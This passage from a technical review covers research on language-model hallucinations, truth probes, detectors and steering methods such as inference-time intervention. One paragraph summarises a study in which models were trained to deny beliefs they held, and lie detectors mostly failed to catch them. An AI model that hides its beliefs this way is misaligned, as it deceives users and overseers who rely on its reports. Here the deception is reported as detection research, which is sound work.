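- Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend little on the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston might give "Portland" as her birthplace.

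To tell the two kinds of hallucination apart, they used the fact that attention carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt during recall. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. KL(P, M) is the sum of p log₂(p/m) over all possible outputs. If we treat all other outputs as a single alternative, blocking that lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.40 bits, and blocking that lowers "Portland" from 30% to 20% gives 0.01 bits. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence of the correct answers as their cut-off and called a wrong answer "associated" if its divergence was higher.

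They applied this to 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, so the data contain no questions about cities, such as the one in their example.

| Group | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual associations | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's wrong answers, but the share is higher for well-known people. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. For those with the fewest views, 1% were associated and 94% were unassociated. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations probably make up more than 16% of the errors they see.

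The blocking test measures how much an answer depends on the subject's name, but that dependence doesn't always come from a stored association with the person. For example, an Italian name makes an Italian first name more likely for the father, even if the model has never encountered the person. Blocking attention to the name would remove this clue too, so some answers in the associated group may be guesses based on the name.

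### What the detectors can separate

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from one kind of hallucination at a time, with 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. Three detectors were probes on the model's internal activity. The other two used a single number, either the probability of the answer or the subject's page views. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

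| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral-7B, the ranges were 0.46–0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.81–0.92 for unassociated ones. A sixth method, which checks whether five sampled answers agree, gave a similar result in Llama, with 0.62 and 0.84 respectively.

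Page views alone, without any use of the model, reached 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations. Much of the probes' success on these errors may therefore come from distinguishing well-known people from obscure ones, which does not help with associated hallucinations. The probes had trained on associated hallucinations, so their low scores on them are not a failure of transfer, as the low scores of many truth probes are.

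An AUROC of 0.69 means that the activations contain some useful information, but too little for a practical detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the best probe caught about 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 32% of correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced one kind of hallucination and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 other prompts. The model then refused 82% of new prompts of the same kind when the hallucinations were unassociated, but only 33% when they were associated.

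The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused many prompts it had answered correctly. It refused 29.5% of these, and only 28% of the prompts that had produced associated hallucinations.

### Is the result circular?

Cheang and colleagues argue that models produce associated hallucinations and correct answers by the same process. To show this, they disrupted three parts of recall, one layer or group of layers at a time: the vectors at the subject, the attention from the subject to the last token, and the vectors at the last token. Disrupting each part affected correct answers and associated hallucinations in much the same layers, and affected unassociated hallucinations less.

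The labels may already guarantee some of this. An answer counts as an associated hallucination only if blocking attention to the subject changes the output a lot, so we should expect attention to the subject to matter for this group. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that disrupting the other two parts provides independent evidence because the labels don't depend on those interventions.

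This reply is only partly convincing. The vectors at the subject can affect the prediction only if later positions attend to them. If blocking that attention changes the answer, corrupting those vectors should usually change it too. The labelling probably also favours confident answers, because a prediction spread thinly over many names has less room for a large change. This could help explain why answer probability fails to detect associated hallucinations.

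Measurements not used in the labelling are better evidence. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors at the subject were about equally long for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token vectors was about 0.2 among correct answers, about 0.2 among associated hallucinations, and 0.5 among unassociated ones. Even these results may partly reflect how well known the people in each group are.

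Circularity is less of a problem for the detection results. Cheang and colleagues selected wrong answers that depend heavily on the subject, which removed a clue that lets a detector succeed without detecting truth. If the activations had contained a strong truth signal, the probes could still have learned it from the training examples.

However, the probes seem to read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the answer is part of the text. At that point the model has not processed a complete statement such as "Obama was born in Chicago", so it can't have judged whether the statement is true. The results are good evidence that a model's state before it answers mostly reflects recall, but much weaker evidence about what the model represents after it has read its own answer.

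### How a familiar name lets a wrong answer through

Chat models often decline to answer questions about people they have no information on. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal behind these refusals in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and found similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

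The researchers looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. One was active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

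These directions affect whether the model answers. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly.

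The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, so these experiments provide little evidence about how strongly the signal acts in normal use. A second test avoided this problem by changing the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply.

The directions also affect recall. Adding the "unknown" direction at a name reduced attention to that name from fact-retrieving heads in later layers, and adding the "known" direction increased it. Cheang and colleagues blocked this same attention to label their data. An inactive familiarity signal could therefore explain why unassociated hallucinations depend so little on the subject and are easy to detect. The signal would not help detect a wrong answer about Obama's birthplace, because his name is equally familiar whether the model answers "Honolulu" or "Chicago".

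In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model from units called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how a circuit functions, then tested them on the real model.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers inhibit this group. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features strongly inhibit the group, and the model answers "Basketball". If the question is about the unknown name Michael Batkin, nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features and the model apologises. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features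 on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The circuit misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact needed to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

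The model answered because the researcher was familiar, and it gave the wrong title by association, since a famous paper on deep learning is a plausible guess for a famous researcher in the field. The answer looks like an associated hallucination, although nobody seems to have applied the blocking test to it.

This account of the circuit is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues needed very strong interventions to change the model's behaviour, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Michael Jordan. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

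Ferrando and colleagues found another direction that may come closer to detecting errors. This direction separated right from wrong answers in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, with an AUROC of 0.73 after they excluded refusals. It is also active on text about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". This suggests that it represents uncertainty, so it would probably miss errors that the model makes confidently.

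### Right answers that models don't give

Other studies suggest that activations do contain information about truth that doesn't appear in a model's answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested where in the text a probe can best detect errors, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes worked best at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

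| Dataset (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | End of the question | Answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Winobias (resolving pronouns) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 |

A probe at the end of the question can detect only whether the model is likely to answer correctly. AUROCs are higher at the answer, which suggests that the model adds information about the answer after producing it. Cheang and colleagues' probes seem to have missed this stage.

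Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one their probe scored highest. This made the model more accurate on all three tasks. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. These gains look larger than they are because the researchers grouped the questions by how often the model failed, and when the usual answer is wrong, almost any other way of choosing will do better.

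In another experiment, which fits the findings on associated hallucinations, they trained probes to recognise different patterns of error on TriviaQA. The probes easily recognised questions to which a model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84–0.90), but did much worse on questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59–0.67). This suggests that consistent errors leave few distinctive traces, though the experiment didn't directly test whether probes can tell right answers from wrong ones.

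Gekhman and colleagues, who found right answers that models never produced in 1,000 attempts, offer an exact definition of such hidden knowledge. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

K is computed both from a probe on the model's activations and from scores based on its output probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher K than any output score. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, but the gap ranged from 14% in Llama-3-8B to 57% in Gemma-2-9B.

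Their example from Gemma-2-9B is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. For each answer, the table shows its probability, the probability of "True" when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct, and the probe's score.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
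| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model strongly favours "BMW", probably because of the engine, but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. If activations reflected only the strength of an association, the probe should have ranked "BMW" first. But this is a single case, and both right answers repeat a word from the question. The probe had been trained on other questions about manufacturers, so it may have learned that a company named in the question is often the right answer.

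The probe's scores also show why its success doesn't contradict the failures that Cheang and colleagues found. Both right answers score below 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would flag them as errors. Ranking answers to one question is easier because the subject is the same for every candidate, so its familiarity can't affect the order. When a detector compares answers to different questions, familiarity can affect the order, and the detector can score "BMW" for a familiar product above a correct answer about an obscure one.

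The practical gains were small. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. A right answer was among the samples for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe often failed to choose it. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses that no probe could identify. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list wherever the model had not produced it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

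### Training a model to predict its own errors

A model might learn to recognise its errors if training rewarded it for doing so. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities from 0.04 to 0.73 on new topics.

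However, the prediction often followed something else, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy, however, is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

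On medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test used problems similar to those in training, while the medical test covered new specialties. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency there too. It seems that a model can learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question, but otherwise relies on how strongly it favours one option.

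Across individual questions, distance from the training data accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in which signal the predictions followed (a correlation of 0.49). The models made their predictions before answering, so the study doesn't test whether they could recognise an error afterwards.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, and that it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If so, some confident errors would be undetectable from inside the model. The argument would not apply to cases like the Volvo bus if the probe there did pick up a fact that the model had stored but failed to use.

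### Checking what a model believes

To score a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers therefore trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to reveal a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One, for example, used feminine forms when translating for a user it believed to be female, then denied having any information about the user's gender. Three detectors based on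 activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.50–0.65 on these models, where guessing would score 0.50. The same detectors had scored 0.81–0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of selection is hard to avoid, because showing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so tests can include only lies that researchers can already detect in some setting.

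## Using truth heads and directions to improve factual accuracy

If a model holds information about truth that its answers don't reflect, changing its activations might make the answers more accurate. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Inference-Time Intervention* on LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and on two chat models built from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Their method, ITI, adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few dozen attention heads while the model generates text. Later studies often use it as a starting point or a baseline.

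### How the intervention works

ITI needs questions with both true and false answers to find the right heads. Li and colleagues took them from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception. One question is about what shape scholars used to think the Earth was (they thought it was round). People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model at the time only 58%.

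Li and colleagues turned the benchmark into 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, recorded the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe on each head. Many probes did no better than guessing. The best one, on head 18 in layer 14, classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

ITI changes only the heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, the truth direction is the difference between the head's average output on true answers and on false ones. Leaving out the MLP, the update for a layer becomes

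new vector = old vector + Σ Qₕ(oₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

The sum runs over the heads in the layer. The output of head h is oₕ, and the matrix Qₕ writes it to the residual stream. For each head that ITI changes, θₕ is a direction of length 1, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. For the other heads, θₕ is zero. The number α sets the strength of the change, which is applied in the same way at every token the model generates.

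Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15, which moves each head's output 15 standard deviations along its truth direction. If σₕ is 0.1, for example, the output moves by 1.5. That probably takes the heads far outside their normal range.

ITI adds the same term, α σₕ θₕ, for every prompt, so it doesn't check answers. Li and colleagues point out that you can build this term into the model's weights as a constant, and they published a version of LLaMA 2 with this change.

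### Gains and costs on TruthfulQA

A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful on this benchmark. The main score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, both as rated by fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B when each method could use 5% of the questions:

| Method | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
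|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Examples and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

ITI made the model much more truthful, but so did putting solved examples in the prompt, without making its answers less informative. Adding ITI to the examples raised the main score by only about two points.

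In the multiple-choice test, the model gets a question right if it gives the true answer a higher probability than each false one. ITI barely changed this score, although it raised the share of truthful written answers by 17.5 points. The intervention may therefore have changed the kind of answer the model writes more than the probabilities it assigns to answers. With more questions for finding the directions and an intervention strength of 20, the multiple-choice score rose somewhat, to 28.8%.

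The gains were larger in the chat models. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthful share. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the intervention in LLaMA-7B, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

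ITI also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, or from about 14 to 29 in perplexity. LLaMA-7B's loss rose less, from 2.16 to 2.48.

The direction of the shift matters. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting the heads in a random direction gave a combined score of 31.2%, almost the same as with no shift, while shifting them in the truth directions gave 42.3%. Shifting every head instead of only the selected ones gave 35.4%.

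Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks without adjusting them. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose modestly on all three, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. However, all three tests measured which supplied answer the model gave the highest probability. For the first two, the choice was between the true answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The results therefore don't show that the model would write more correct answers itself.

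### What TruthfulQA rewards

Much of the case for ITI depends on TruthfulQA, which has since drawn criticism. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team responded with a new version that offers only two choices. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) explains that many of the reference answers paraphrase each other, so a model that sees all the options at once can often pick the odd one out. Li and colleagues scored each answer separately, as the benchmark originally required, so this particular trick can't explain their results.

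A second problem, which affects them more directly, is that the wording of an answer can hint at whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers in the two-choice version begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A classifier that used six such features without seeing the question identified 68.9% of answers correctly.

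ITI computes its directions from the same kind of answers, so they may partly represent starting with "No" or hedging. Steering the model that way would raise its score on a benchmark full of misconceptions, but wouldn't help with a question like "Who wrote this book?" The best head's 83.3% is still well above the six features' score, but the two figures come from different versions of the data, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the head adds.

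*Judging by the Cover* offers two test sets that could check for this. The first is a reduced set of 476 pairs, on which the same kind of classifier scores only 52.2% and 14 open models keep roughly the same ranking. The second has 131 questions and reverses the pattern, so the false answers hedge or begin with a negation and the true ones are plain assertions. Nobody seems to have tested ITI on either set. If its gains disappeared on the reversed set, the directions would mostly represent style.

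TruthfulQA also measures something different from recall, because a model can often avoid repeating a popular myth just by being cautious, without knowing the right answer. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on TruthfulQA and on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions that require a specific fact, such as a name or date. The model answered 70% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully but only 4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

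### Newer models and other tasks

Later tests of ITI have produced very different results. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-5.1 rate the model's answers to TruthfulQA. Average truthfulness rose only from 56.4% to 57.6%, and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%. GPT-5.1 had no reference answers to check against, so these scores aren't comparable with the original ones, but the truthfulness gain of about one point is much smaller than the 17 to 34 points Li and colleagues reported.

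*REAL* (2025) reports that ITI alone failed on Qwen models and Llama 3.1. It suggests the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Ranking the heads differently made the method work. With 48 newly chosen heads and the same kind of vectors, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that GPT-5 mini judged truthful rose from 57.5% to 80.6%, and the share it judged informative rose from 25.8% to 39.8%. Steering heads can therefore still bring large gains on TruthfulQA, but most of the model's answers remained uninformative.

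Some later methods try to limit the side effects of steering. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) intervenes only on some answers and adjusts the steering strength for each one. This allowed stronger steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the model's answers still became less informative as the strength and the number of steered heads increased.

Choi and colleagues developed a method of their own that doesn't add a constant. It multiplies each head's output by

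gate = 1 + λ(s − s̄)

where s is the accuracy of the head's probe, s̄ is the average for its layer and λ is a constant. With a λ of 4.5, the model would multiply the output of a head that scores 0.80 in a layer with an average of 0.70 by 1.45. Because the method amplifies what a head already writes, its effect depends on the prompt, unlike that of ITI.

The probes behind these gates were trained on HaluEval, a benchmark of right and made-up answers to questions about a supplied passage. The six wording features from *Judging by the Cover* separate right from wrong answers even better here than in TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the made-up answers differ in length. In the examples Choi and colleagues print, the right answer is "Isla Fisher" and the made-up one is a full sentence. Some of their "truthful heads" may therefore respond to long answers.

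The results on HaluEval itself are also less impressive than they look. When Vicuna-7B judged whether answers were factual, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one of the two verdicts, rose from 13% to 29%. But its accuracy stayed at about 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model mostly just gave that verdict more often. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 28% to 35%, which is still worse than guessing. On TruthfulQA, the method raised or lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's truthfulness by about a point, depending on which model's probes supplied the scores.

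Steering has done no better on reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) fitted directions that separate correct from incorrect reasoning on a synthetic search task, then used them to steer attention heads on 256 new problems. Steering did not consistently improve the model's answers, whether the heads were selected or random. In one configuration that steered all 22 available heads, three outcomes improved and seven got worse.

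### Selected heads and random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether ITI's success in Alpaca-7B shows that the selected heads are where the model represents truth. Using ITI's own vectors, they first compared steering 16 heads with accurate probes to steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the selected heads worked much better, and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

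That comparison favours the selected heads, because ITI uses the same activations to choose a head and to compute its vector. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit to make truthful answers more probable and untruthful ones less probable, and it added this vector to the residual stream:

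(a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W writes to the residual stream, and a and b are learned. They restrict the edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

With these trained edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training all the heads' output weights. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each made the model about as truthful and informative as the earlier edits had, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The heads that ITI selects are good places to add its simple vector, but that doesn't show that truth is located there. Similarly, researchers could insert new facts into layers where causal tracing had not located the old ones.

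The random heads' results may depend partly on other heads, though. The restriction applies only to b, which determines where the edit writes, while the edit's strength, a · o, depends on every head in the layer. An edit that writes through a random head could therefore still use a truth signal from a better head in the same layer. Restricting a in the same way would show whether edits through random heads work without that signal.

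### Stronger preferences, same mistakes

None of these tests shows whether steering corrects a model's factual errors. An experiment in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* comes closer, because it uses SimpleQA Verified, a checked set of about 1,000 factual questions. Ying and colleagues paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type from another question, such as another person's name. They then measured the gap

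d = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

in Llama-3.1-8B, before and after adding a truth direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15. Directions specific to one domain widened the gap by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which they had fitted to all domains together, narrowed it by 0.07.

These changes are small. Widening the gap by 0.05 raises the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5%. If the right answer is twice as likely as the wrong one, the ratio goes from 2 to 2.1. If it is half as likely, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.53, and the wrong answer is still more likely. To make the two equally likely in that second case, the gap would have to grow by 0.69, almost 14 times as much.

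Steering had less effect where the model was wrong. Ying and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the model preferred the right answer. In the top tenth, the specific directions widened the gap between right and wrong answers by about 0.10, while the general direction narrowed it by about 0.11. In the bottom tenth, where the model preferred the wrong answer, both kinds of direction had minimal effects.

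This is what you would expect if steering amplifies a preference the model already has. The added vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia. At most, it can make later layers rely more on what the model has retrieved, which may help if that includes "Canberra" but not if it is only "Sydney". By contrast, the arithmetic repair by Bertolazzi and colleagues could correct wrong verdicts because the vector they moved came from the same prompt and contained information about the right sum.

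Even the positive effect may not make the model answer more questions correctly. The specific directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer but left that of the right answer unchanged. The wrong answers were taken from other questions, so the model would rarely have given them anyway. They were also easy to rule out. The model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on about nine questions in ten, although models of this size can answer few SimpleQA questions correctly. A harder test would use the model's own wrong answer as the alternative and also check the answers the model writes.

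Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction does harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the gap even more. If a general direction is only a combination of specific ones, it may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

### A scholar from the year 1500

If a model's answers depend on its truth directions, removing those directions should change the answers. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a November 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong. The post is short, and Ghosh describes the mechanism as less certain than the main effect, so the results need confirmation.

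Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labelled as true 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3–6% without the persona. Truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true when the models used the persona. A related post, *When role-playing, do models believe what they say?* (2026), describes a useful control for such experiments, which is to compare falsehoods that people of the period believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. Both kinds are false, so a difference between them must come from the persona.

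The probes' outputs changed along with the model's answers, but the answers didn't seem to depend on the directions the probes used. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect shrank by only 0–13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of period falsehoods a model accepts from 5% to 65%, removing 13% of that effect would lower the share only to about 57%.

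Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but the direction it used accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict a model's answer without detecting the information that causes it.

Marks and Tegmark moved Llama-2-13B's verdicts most of the way from "false" to "true" by adding a truth direction. This result is compatible with Ghosh's, because their experiment tested whether a strong push along the direction is enough to change a verdict, while Ghosh tested whether the model needs the direction. A model can respond to the push and still normally reach its answer by another route.

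Truth may still play a part in the answers, even though the removal had little effect. Ying and colleagues erased several truth directions in turn and still found others, so the models in Ghosh's experiment may have kept the same information in directions that the probes missed. Ghosh also used only linear probes, which can't detect information stored in a non-linear form. Still, a direction whose removal has so little effect is unlikely to be a good way to control a model's answers.

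### Reading the signal instead of changing it

Even if a signal doesn't affect the model's answer, a detector can use it to warn users that the answer is wrong. The system can also abstain by withholding any answer that the detector flags. This can raise accuracy on the remaining answers, but it can't correct the wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Its detector performs like the best probe on associated hallucinations, catching 60% of the errors and wrongly flagging 32% of the correct answers. If the system withheld every flagged answer, it would withhold 36 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Accuracy on the remaining 51 would be about 53%, up from 40%, but the user would get only 27 right answers instead of 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

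The same effect can make a method look more factual than it is. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared five training methods on the same base model. On SimpleQA, a method called FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining more questions (85.1%, up from 81.2%). The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

A detector can also choose among several candidate answers, so that the model always gives an answer. Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. both got more right answers this way, but this method works only if one of the candidates is right.

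Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, built such a chooser, called TruthV, from MLPs instead of attention heads. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called value vectors:

MLP output = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

The vectors v are part of the model's weights, and the activations k depend on the input. Liu and colleagues looked for value vectors whose activation is highest when a question is followed by its right answer. They ran each candidate answer through the model, read the activations at the last token, and used 30 labelled examples to find the 0.1% of value vectors for which the right answer most often gave the highest activation. On a new question, each of these vectors counts as one vote for the candidate that activates it most, and the candidate with the most votes is chosen. Vectors that are least active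 on the right answer work about as well when each counts as a vote for the candidate that activates it least.

The table shows average accuracy on ten multiple-choice datasets. The first method picks the answer with the highest probability, and the second uses the size of attention heads' outputs.

| Model | Answer probability | Attention heads | MLP value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
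| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0% | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.7% | 57.8% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.1% | 71.9% | 78.4% |

On TruthfulQA, TruthV scored 61–70% in the four smaller models, compared with 35–47% for answer probability. This is encouraging because the 30 labelled examples used for this test came from a different dataset of science questions, so the vectors can't have learned from them that true answers in TruthfulQA tend to begin with "No".

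It is less clear that the vectors track truth. Several of the ten datasets ask for the most sensible continuation of a scene or conversation, so a signal for plausibility would do well on them. On yes/no questions about common sense, TruthV scored only 54–61% in the four smaller models, and answer probability did better in three of them. The words closest to the best vectors have no apparent connection to truth. TruthV scored 80–94% on HaluEval's questions, but answer length could explain much of that.

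The vectors are also unsuitable for a simple alarm. Within a question, the best ones tend to be more active on the right answer, but the overall level of activity varies from question to question. Here is an example with invented activations:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Capital of Palau | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The vector ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A cut-off of 0.5 would accept "Sydney" for Australia and reject the right answer for Palau. Liu and colleagues found this kind of overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers in every model they examined. Gekhman and colleagues' probe had a similar weakness on the question about the Volvo bus.

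Choosing new vectors for each dataset also greatly improves accuracy. When Liu and colleagues selected vectors on a dataset about conversations and applied them to science questions in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was about 55%, compared with 75% for vectors selected on science questions. Guessing among the eight options would score 12.5%, so part of the signal transfers. But selecting vectors with 30 labelled examples from the new dataset generally worked better than using a full training set from another one.

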